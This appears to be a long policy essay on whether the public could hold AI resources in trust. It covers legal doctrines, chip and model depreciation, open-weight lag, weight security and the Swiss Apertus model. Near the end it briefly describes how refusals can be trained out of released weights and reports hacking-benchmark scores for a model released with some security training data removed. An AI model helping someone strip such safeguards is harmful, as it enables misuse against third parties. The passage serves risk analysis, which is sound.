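Many programmers now put their questions to chatbots. The AI company can keep these exchanges, but other programmers cannot read them. Later generations lose those answers, which gives the public a stronger reason to complain than the past use of old text does. Spending the money on the upkeep of public sites might replace the missing answers, but a fund of company shares would not.

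### The public trust doctrine

Some lawyers look for the public's claim in the public trust doctrine, the rule that a state holds certain natural resources for its people and may not freely give them away. American courts usually trace it to Roman law, which treated the air, running water, the sea and its shores as common to everyone. Early American cases, such as an 1821 dispute over oysters in a New Jersey river, were mostly about navigation and fishing.

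The leading case is *Illinois Central Railroad Co. v. Illinois* (1892). In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railway company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, along Chicago's waterfront. The legislature repealed the grant four years later, but the company claimed it still owned the land. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state. Justice Stephen Field wrote that Illinois held the lakebed "in trust for the people of the State" and could not give up that trust. The state could transfer small parcels if doing so served the public or did no substantial harm to the public's interest in the rest. Three of the seven justices who took part dissented. They saw no reason why a state that could sell small parcels could not also sell large ones, and they pointed out that a state that regretted its bargain could buy the land back by compulsory purchase.

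The doctrine can also limit rights that people have used for decades. In 1940 California let Los Angeles take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake. By 1979 the lake had dropped 43 feet and shrunk from 85 to 60 square miles, and coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the Supreme Court of California held that the state has continuing authority over such waters, so the city could not claim a permanent right to take water once the harm became clear.

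The court did not forbid the city from taking water. Much of California depends on water from distant streams, so the state may permit some harm as long as it considers the public's interest first and avoids the harm where feasible. Mirasola reports in *Common Heritage as Public Trust* that the lake had risen ten feet by 2010 under the measures that followed.

In both cases the public's right came first. Illinois held the lakebed before the railway did, and Los Angeles got its permits from California. AI companies did not get their models from a state, so a court would have to create the public's ownership before protecting it. The doctrine would fit better if a public body built its own machines or models and a later government wanted to sell them cheaply.

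Legal scholars disagree about how far the public trust doctrine can extend. Courts have already expanded it from fisheries to parks, beaches and groundwater. *The Public Trust in Data* (Huq 2022) argues that states and cities should apply it to personal data, such as phone location records. Firms would keep the data on their own computers, but the public would own it in trust and could charge for commercial use.

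Huq argues that the public can have a claim to data even though people make it, because the Chicago lakebed, though natural, also owed its value to the investment around it. In his view, courts protect a resource for fear that exclusively private use will spoil it, which can happen even to something that cannot run out, such as data. He also draws on the philosopher John Locke, who held that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. On that view, if millions of people produced the data together, they have a claim to own it together.

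These replies work less well for model weights. Under US law, nobody owns bare facts, so Huq can say that a public trust would not take the data from an existing owner. But weights have a holder, who spent a lot of money to make them and usually keeps them secret. Under Locke's argument, the developer also has a claim, because its engineers added their labour to the text. A legislature could use Huq's reasoning to charge for public data used in a model, but it would need another reason to claim the model itself.

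In *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public*, Huffman (2015) objects to extending the doctrine even to other natural resources. He says it historically gave people a right to navigate and fish on navigable waters and little else. He argues that a court that declares a new public right overrides private rights without compensation and makes law, which is the legislature's job. He adds that judges have mostly not adopted the law professor Joseph Sax's 1970 call for a broader doctrine. About 900 scholarly articles had cited it, but only about three dozen courts had. Ryan (2025) finds that in climate lawsuits brought by young people, trust claims have done better where a state constitution explicitly provides for them.

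This criticism applies only partly to Huq, because he wants legislatures and cities to create the trust by ordinary democratic means. Huffman's point about compensation would still apply if a legislature claimed existing models.

### The common heritage of mankind

International law has a doctrine for places that no country owns, which might seem to suit a resource with authors all over the world. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed using income from deep seabed mining to help poor countries. In 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed beyond national limits the "common heritage of mankind" and barred every state from claiming it.

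The convention created an International Seabed Authority to license mining. It also created a mining business, the Enterprise, to work alongside private companies. According to Mirasola, anyone who wanted to mine had to identify two sites and leave one for the Enterprise. Applicants had to pay $500,000, and then $1 million a year once they had a contract. They also had to share technology with the Enterprise, and part of the proceeds would go to developing countries.

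The countries that had the technology refused these terms. The United States voted against the convention, and most other rich countries also objected. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the mining rules to persuade them to join. They dropped the technology transfers and the compulsory contributions to the Enterprise, and they gave rich countries the power to block payments to poor ones. Most countries have now joined, but the United States has not, and in 2025 its government moved to license seabed mining under American law. A similar agreement for the Moon has attracted only 18 countries, none with a significant space programme of its own.

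AI would be a harder case than the deep seabed. Nobody was mining the seabed commercially when diplomats declared it common heritage, so no company had to give up a working business. AI companies already sell their models, and most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, either of which could refuse to take part.

Mirasola suggests that states stop arguing over one general doctrine and settle four things for each resource: what the trust covers, who benefits, who looks after it, and how the beneficiaries can enforce their rights. A trust could plausibly cover the public text that AI models are trained on, since no state owns it. The beneficiaries are less clear, because after decades of debate lawyers still disagree about whether "mankind" means people or their governments. Mirasola also hopes to move the discussion away from redistribution, but most people who claim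 a share of AI are asking for redistribution.

### What protects the weights now

Anyone who claims the weights themselves must deal with companies' existing rights in them. Copyright may give the companies little protection. In the United States, it protects original work by a human author, whereas a training algorithm sets the numbers in a weights file. The Supreme Court also requires some originality in a collection of facts, and in 1991 it refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory. Developers can argue that their engineers shape the weights by choosing the data and training methods, and courts have not yet settled the question.

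Trade secret law gives stronger protection. It covers information that is valuable because others do not have it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can sue an employee or a hacker who takes the weights, but not a rival who arrives at similar weights independently, and the protection ends once the weights are public. Companies fill some of the gaps with contracts, which bind only those who agree to them. A company's terms of service commonly forbid customers to train a competing model on its model's answers, and some licences for open-weight models restrict what people may do with the models.

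Copyright expires, but a trade secret can last as long as its holder keeps it, which weakens Crowcroft and colleagues' comparison with books. Libraries usually have copies of a book by the time its copyright ends, but a company can delete an old model without ever releasing it, leaving later generations nothing to inherit.

If the US government simply ordered a company to hand over its weights, the company could demand compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, which the government may not take without paying. The case concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to regulators.

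A government could instead try to bargain for a copy of the weights. Under patent law, an inventor publishes an invention in return for about twenty years of exclusive rights. A legislature could offer developers a similar period of protection for their weights if they deposited a copy in a public archive, which would release it when the period ended. A company that trusted its own security might still prefer to keep its weights secret.

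## How fast chips and models lose their value

Chips and models lose value even when nobody uses them, whereas an oil owner who waits twenty years still has every barrel, though the price may have changed. An AI company that deposited its weights in a public archive in 2026, for release in 2046, would probably give up very little, because almost anyone could train a better model by then.

Chips lose value as they wear out and as better chips appear. Models don't wear out, but researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train a model of the same ability, so an old model becomes easy to match.

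### Wear

Some investors believe that AI chips last only one to three years under heavy use. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the belief to a single post from 2024 that quoted an unnamed engineer at Alphabet, Google's parent company. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.)

At Delta, an American academic supercomputer, technicians replaced four of 448 older Nvidia A100 chips in two and a half years and two of 608 H100s in five months. Both figures come to less than 1% a year, though six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Few of these interruptions meant a dead chip, because a restart clears most memory errors.

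Cloud companies also keep chips much longer than three years. Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after its launch, and Google retired the P100 after nine. Zeoli reports that chip failure was not the reason in either case.

### What an old chip earns

A chip that still works may earn much less than it used to. In the summer of 2023, when H100s were scarce, one rented for more than $8 an hour. By early 2025 the short-term price was $3.60, and in October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. One-year contracts recovered to $2.35 by March 2026, and the short-term price was $2.75 in September.

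Amazon charged $4.10 an hour to rent an Nvidia A100 chip in 2020. Six years later, the price was between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli puts the decline at 18% a year.

The decline is partly because newer chips do more for the money. In the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 989 trillion. A dollar spent on an A100 in 2020 bought at most 270 million billion operations. A dollar spent on an H100 in September 2026 bought nearly five times as many, an improvement of about 30% a year. This estimate is rough because it compares Amazon's list price with a later short-term price, and shortages affect both.

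A chip also earns much of its income early. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs of $0.40 an hour, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns about $12,000 a year for three more years, it will have earned half of its lifetime income in the first two years.

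That owner bought during a shortage. At the October 2025 contract price, the same chip would earn about $8,000 a year and take five years to recover its cost.

### The dispute over useful lives

Companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its expected life is four years, but $5,000 if it is eight, as Rajgopal explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). Assuming a longer life makes profits look higher, even though the chip is the same.

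The big cloud companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years and now mostly assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). The investor Michael Burry has called this kind of change a common fraud. He estimates that it will lead the industry to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

The companies disagree about how long their equipment stays useful. In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated life of some equipment from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI, and took a charge of about $920 million for machines it decided to retire early. In the same reporting season, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. Cooper thinks both could be right, because accounting rules base a machine's life on how long the particular company plans to use it. A company that sells its chips after three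 years should also subtract the resale price from their cost.

For a trust, the choice of depreciation method affects how much each generation receives. Straight-line depreciation, the usual method, would write off Zeoli's $40,000 chip at $6,667 a year for six years. A trust that paid out all income above that amount would distribute about $25,800 in the first year, nearly five times the $5,300 it would distribute in the sixth.

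Another accounting method, sum-of-years-digits, charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on. The trust would then pay out about $21,100 in the first year and $10,100 in the sixth, which is still uneven, but much less so.

A growing trust can easily overestimate what it can afford. Most of its chips are new and earning well, but straight-line depreciation charges the same amount each year of a chip's life. Zeoli calculates that depreciation takes 31% of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows by 50% a year and 40% when it stops growing. A payout set during the growth years would probably have to fall later.

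### Cheaper ways to match a model

To measure how quickly training methods improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a way to compare models from different years. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and estimated a single capability number for each model. They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × log F + b

C is capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Models in one family share training methods, so comparing large and small members gives k. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168.

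With k fixed, Ho and colleagues could calculate b for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with log F lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about one-sixth of the compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6).

Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and chip prices stay the same. If the compute needed to match it falls sixfold each year, matching it would cost about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three.

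The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, so matching the model after three years would cost $16 million. Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain and a cost of $125,000, though Ho and colleagues trust that family less. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Even a fourfold gain would cut the model's replacement cost by more than 98% in three years.

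A newcomer would in practice need more than $4.6 million, because that estimate covers only the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Some new methods also help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A gain measured on the largest models might therefore shrink in a run with less than a hundredth of the compute.

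Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that methods matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first round of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and credited rapid algorithmic progress. Some of these models were the most capable of their time. On H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $190 million at September's short-term rental prices.

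This figure makes it less likely that a leading model requires enormous spending, but it doesn't give a yearly rate of progress and may not apply to Anthropic's largest models.

Progress in the later stages of training can make an expensive model obsolete within months. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. In July, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API for developers.

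The rate of progress may be changing, since AI now does part of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Radar Digital reports that progress in capabilities has not sped up as much, and researchers do not agree on why.

A trustee would find it hard to follow these changes from outside. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

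### How soon open-weight models catch up

A frontier model loses much of its scarcity once people can download one that is about as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, it counts the time from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests to the day the open-weight model's developer published the weights.

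The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released. The lag shows no clear trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

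Other methods give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its own capability index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds a lag of 4.4 months.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached these scores in private well before they released a model.

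Even if open-weight developers stopped publishing, the leading companies would still have to compete with one another. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another on Ho and colleagues' scale, and the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year. At that rate, the tenth-best model was about four months behind the best.

### Paying for replacements

Suppose a trust owns $10 billion of chips that last five years. It must set aside $2 billion a year to replace them. If it also wants to pay out 5% of their original value each year, or $500 million, it needs an annual income of $2.5 billion after paying for electricity and staff, which is 25% of what the chips cost. A trust that earned 15% would lose $500 million a year before any payouts, even though it might look far more successful than Norway's fund.

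This target depends heavily on how long the chips last. The trust needs to earn 17.5% if they last eight years and about 38% if they last three.

Hartwick's rule leads to the same calculation because chips depreciate. The trust can pay out only its income net of depreciation, which here is $500 million of the $2.5 billion. It has to save the other four-fifths to keep its wealth constant, whereas the country with the twenty-year oilfield had to save a little over half of its first year's oil income.

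A trust that exists to provide computing has to keep buying chips even when shares would earn more, so it can't simply choose the best investment, as an oil-rich country can with its savings.

Whether $2 billion a year is the right amount depends on what the trust has promised. If it only needs to supply the same amount of computing, better chips will lower the cost of replacing its current ones. If chips improve by 30% a year, the same capacity would cost about $2.7 billion after five years, so the trust could set aside about $540 million a year.

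But people in 2031 will probably want to run that year's models, which may need much more computing. By Zeoli's figures, the four largest buyers of AI equipment planned to invest about $670 billion in 2026, up from about $230 billion in 2024. If a trust had spent $2 billion in each of those years, its spending would have fallen from 0.9% of theirs to 0.3%.

The value of model weights is even harder to maintain this way. If the cost of replacing a model falls to a sixth each year, the replacement cost of a $1 billion model falls by $833 million in the first year. A trust that wanted to preserve its capital would need to earn that much from the model before paying anything out.

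### Why AI rents can disappear

An oilfield with low production costs usually keeps that advantage over its rivals for as long as it produces, but an AI company's rent comes from a temporary lead over other developers or from a bottleneck, something scarce that others need and can't quickly make.

A company with the only model that can do a valuable task can charge close to what the task is worth. Once several models can do the task, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Mozilla found that one open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one index and was priced at 30% as much. The average price customers paid for AI models fell by 39% between October and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models rather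 than companies cutting prices.

Leading companies can stay ahead by making models that do something new. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight developers as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But a company has to pay for another round of research and training to gain each new lead. Economists call the earnings from such an investment quasi-rent. These earnings are well above the cost of running the machine or model, but investors would not have funded it without expecting them, so a government cannot safely take them all.

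Chips are the clearest bottleneck. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). For every $100 of sales, the goods cost Nvidia about $25 to produce. The other $75 also has to cover research and a return for investors, but some of it is probably economic rent. A public body that buys chips at these prices pays that rent.

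High margins encourage other companies to make chips, and high rental prices encourage cloud companies to buy more of them. Supply may already be catching up. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, but EconoTimes reported the same week that rental prices had risen.

Competition might not erode every rent. A company could keep customers who find it inconvenient to switch, or use private data that rivals cannot obtain. If AI takes over most AI research, the company with the best model might also use it to extend its lead. A trust could then earn a great deal from a claim on that company, but it would have to choose the right company in advance or hold claims on all the companies.

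| Asset | What reduces its value | How fast | How the owner can keep an income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil in the ground | Pumping it, or a fall in the oil price | Over decades, at a pace the owner partly controls | Invest the proceeds in other assets |
| Chips | Better chips and growing supply, with a little wear | A100 rents fell about 18% a year from 2020 to 2026 | Buy new chips every few years |
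| Weights | Newer models and cheaper training methods | Open-weight models catch up in roughly two to ten months | Train or acquire new models |
| Shares | Falling profits or the company's failure | No fixed rate | Hold many companies and replace those that decline |

When a fund holds shares, as Norway's does, the companies it invests in pay for replacements. A company that doesn't can still lose most of its value.

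### What keeps its value

Old chips can remain profitable for years. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so its owner makes a surplus even when renting it out for $1.02 an hour. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after their launch. A trust that had already recovered the cost of such chips could offer them cheaply to schools or researchers who don't need the latest hardware.

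Scarcity can also raise the price of an old chip. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, even though Nvidia was already shipping much newer ones. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, gives the details. Kress was describing the highest renewals, and Nvidia benefits if buyers expect its chips to hold their value. A trustee could welcome such a rise but shouldn't plan on it, because chips, unlike oil, can be manufactured.

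The buildings, land and power connections around the chips last much longer. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At that ratio, a trust with $10 billion of chips would have another $5 billion in its sites. If the sites last 25 years on average, they would lose $200 million a year, a tenth of what the chips lose.

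Cooper explains that international accounting rules require a company to depreciate parts such as buildings and chips separately, but American rules do not. A trust would do well to separate them anyway, so that long-lived buildings don't make its chips look more durable than they are.

A site with a large power connection may gain value, since a new connection can take years to obtain. The buildings may still need expensive changes, because new chips often require more power and different cooling. Land and grid capacity are probably the parts of AI infrastructure most like an oilfield, because they are scarce, hard to move, and still useful in thirty years.

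Old weights can also stay useful after they have lost their market value. A model that translates official letters well in 2026 will translate them just as well in 2036, if someone still has the chips and software to run it. Developers can improve an existing model with further training after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A public body could extend a model's life this way for much less than the cost of starting again, though the model would still fall behind newer ones.

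## Model weights that can be copied

A public body that wants to keep an old model running, or improve it with further training, needs a copy of the weights. It can try to control the weights file, who has permission to use it, and the compute that runs the model. Someone who steals the file still lacks permission to use it, and a licensee who has both can't run the model without chips.

### From a secret file to a public download

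Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was private until 23 October 2026. While a developer keeps a model private, it can exclude everyone else and can undo almost any decision by retraining the model, fixing a fault or deleting it, but the public gets no use from the model.

On 23 October Moonshot put the model into its apps and its API, the service that lets other companies' programs send the model questions, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The weights stayed on machines that Moonshot controlled, and customers received only answers. A company that sells access this way can turn customers away, raise its prices or withdraw the model, but it can't take back answers it has already sent.

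Moonshot could next have licensed copies to selected universities or cloud companies. The owner of a licensed model can sue a licensee that breaks the contract, but usually can't verify that the licensee has deleted the file. A single careless licensee could also leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

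Moonshot instead published the weights on 4 November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a model-specific licence, so the company could perhaps sue a business that ignored the terms. But it has no way to find and delete every copy. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had missed a required safety test. Other people had already downloaded it and soon posted it again.

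Even after an open release, many people can't afford the compute to run a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. But to answer quickly, the chips need all the weights in fast memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Holding the model would take 35 H100s, or in practice five servers with eight each. At September's short-term price of $2.75 an hour per chip, renting those 40 chips would cost about $960,000 a year.

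The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at each step. This saves calculation but not memory, because the next step may need different parameters. Five servers can handle questions from many people, so the cost per person may be low, but somebody has to pay for the servers first.

### Leaks, theft and distillation

People with legitimate access have caused some of the best-known leaks. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had supplied for early testing. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. The files were not about model weights, but the case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed.

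Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security for model weights in 2024. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. At level 3 it can stop criminal groups and many insiders, and at level 5 it can withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states. RAND expected level 5 to take years of work and help from governments.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need 32 days to send out a file the size of K3.1 Pro, which gives security staff time to notice. A model with 8 billion parameters would take just over two hours.

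Public rules on securing model weights are still fairly loose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to protect the weights of their riskiest models against outsiders and insiders. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard.

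Securing the weights file does not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers to train a copy. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a small Llama model for less than $100. In a brief comparison, people rated the two models' answers about equally, although the copy was much weaker on facts.

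In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted 16 million exchanges and attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Even if the accusation is accurate, distillation would explain only part of Moonshot's success, because the company still needed a capable model to start from and the compute to train it.

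A company can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. A public trustee would have less freedom to do so. If it had promised access to every resident, it couldn't turn people away simply because they asked a lot of questions.

### What a duty to keep the weights could mean

A trustee who hands over a copy of a model's weights still has them, whereas the public stood to lose the Chicago lakebed when Illinois granted it to a railway. A duty never to give the weights away could therefore mean never losing the file, never letting anyone else have it, or making sure that the public can always use it. An open release would breach a duty of secrecy, but it would also make the file harder to lose and easier for the public to use.

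The terms of the trust would need to say whether the trustee's duty is to keep the weights secret or to provide the public with a working model. One leak could make a duty of secrecy impossible to perform. A court could order the thief or a careless trustee to pay for the lost income, but no order would make the weights secret again. A trustee with a duty to provide the model could carry on much as before, because it would still have the weights and the chips.

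Secrecy loses most of its commercial value within months, as open-weight models catch up. The European code doesn't require signatories to secure a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A trustee could adopt a similar rule, keeping a new model private while it earns money or poses a new danger and publishing it once an equally capable open model exists. The trustee would have to compare specific abilities as well as overall scores, because a model that is average at most things might be unusually good at designing toxins.

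### Whether to publish

Open release is arguably the fullest form of public holding, because a developer can give everyone a whole model, which no government could do with an oilfield. Once the weights are released, a later minister can't sell them or restrict them to paying customers, and researchers can examine them without asking permission. If people keep copies in many countries, the model can survive a fire, a war or a bankruptcy, and someone born in 2060 can have it on the same terms as someone alive today. A trustee that keeps the weights secret is denying its beneficiaries something they could all have without depriving one another.

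Publishing the weights also means losing most of the income that could have paid for the next model. The more serious objection is that some models could help people cause great harm, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

Moonshot tried to reduce that risk by changing what K3.1 Pro learned. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the company had noticed its models getting better at hacking as it scaled up the later stages of training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the training of the open release and kept the ordinary programming work.

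Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. The older Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The cuts doubled the failure rate, but Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its previous one.

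Moonshot argues in its defence that open models should not expand what attackers can do. It says that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. By Moonshot's own count, K3.1 Pro is also weaker than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%. Moonshot adds that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes this argument seriously but points out that outsiders can't check results from an internal test.

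The comparison with closed models is the weakest part of this defence. A company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks and close the attacker's account, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. The comparison with DeepSeek is better, since an attacker could have used DeepSeek's model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the previous release to justify its own, and the hacking ability available to everyone can keep rising even though no single release adds much.

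Moonshot had good reason to remove training data instead of only teaching the model to refuse. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, as Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on a Swiss public model. Before releasing that model, they made versions with the refusals removed and tested what those could do.

Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to restore. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained small models from scratch without text relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text. However, Moonshot made its cuts only in the later stages of training, and hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which few developers would want to remove. Someone with enough compute could probably restore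 much of what Moonshot removed.

A trustee can publish secret model weights later, but it can't make them secret again once they are published. It could therefore reasonably publish a translation model immediately and hold back a model that would help attackers more than anything already available.

### Apertus

Apertus is one of the most complete examples of a publicly funded open model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They published versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training data, the code and weights saved at different points in training. Anyone may use it commercially for free.

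EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* reports that CSCS contributed more than 10 million chip-hours and that the board overseeing the federal universities also provided funding. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, added support. The original technical report, *Apertus* (2025), says the main training run took about 6 million chip-hours. Those hours would cost about $16.5 million at September's rental price for H100s, which are similar chips. The run took 6.7 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of 10^26, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

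In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also interpret images and sound. They continued training the old models instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues estimate that this extra training took roughly 2 million chip-hours, but the whole project received an allocation of 9 million. A public body that planned only for the final training run would have run out of computing time long before finishing the project.

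Xu and colleagues also compared the larger Apertus with other open models before the final stages of training. OLMo 3, from the American non-profit Ai2, is also fully open. The Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5 but not its training data.

| Average score (%) | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3 (32B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 68.1 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
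| Factual knowledge | 44.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 42.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual tasks | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Apertus has improved a lot at reasoning, but it remains far behind Qwen3.5, a model less than half its size. It comes close only on multilingual tasks. Ibrahim reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at launch. The gap exists partly because the developers left out restrictively licensed material and respected websites' requests not to have their pages used, even requests made after the pages had been collected.

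The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. This especially helps the canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages and has to keep them confidential. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, has tested Apertus but not yet used it for clients, because too many of its answers went beyond what the sources supported. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, though the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

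Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This seems a sensible aim for a small country. But the model still needs successors, and because it is free to use, it earns no licence fees to pay for them. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about whether it should. Unlike a fund that can cover its spending from its returns, the project has to keep persuading public bodies to pay for it.

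### Who runs an open model

Tan and colleagues argue that open-weight models will not give everyone access to AI unless public institutions also run and maintain them. They compare an open model to a library whose books are free, but which is so large that readers have to hire a guide to find one. On this view, governments should help pay for running models, adapting them and gathering data, as well as for the initial training.

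They also warn that companies can change their minds. Meta's Llama licence is revocable, and Meta has reportedly moved towards closed models. In April 2026 Alibaba ended free access to a coding service based on its Qwen models. These are good reasons not to count on a company's next model or free service, but they matter less for weights people have already downloaded, especially under a licence the company can't revoke.

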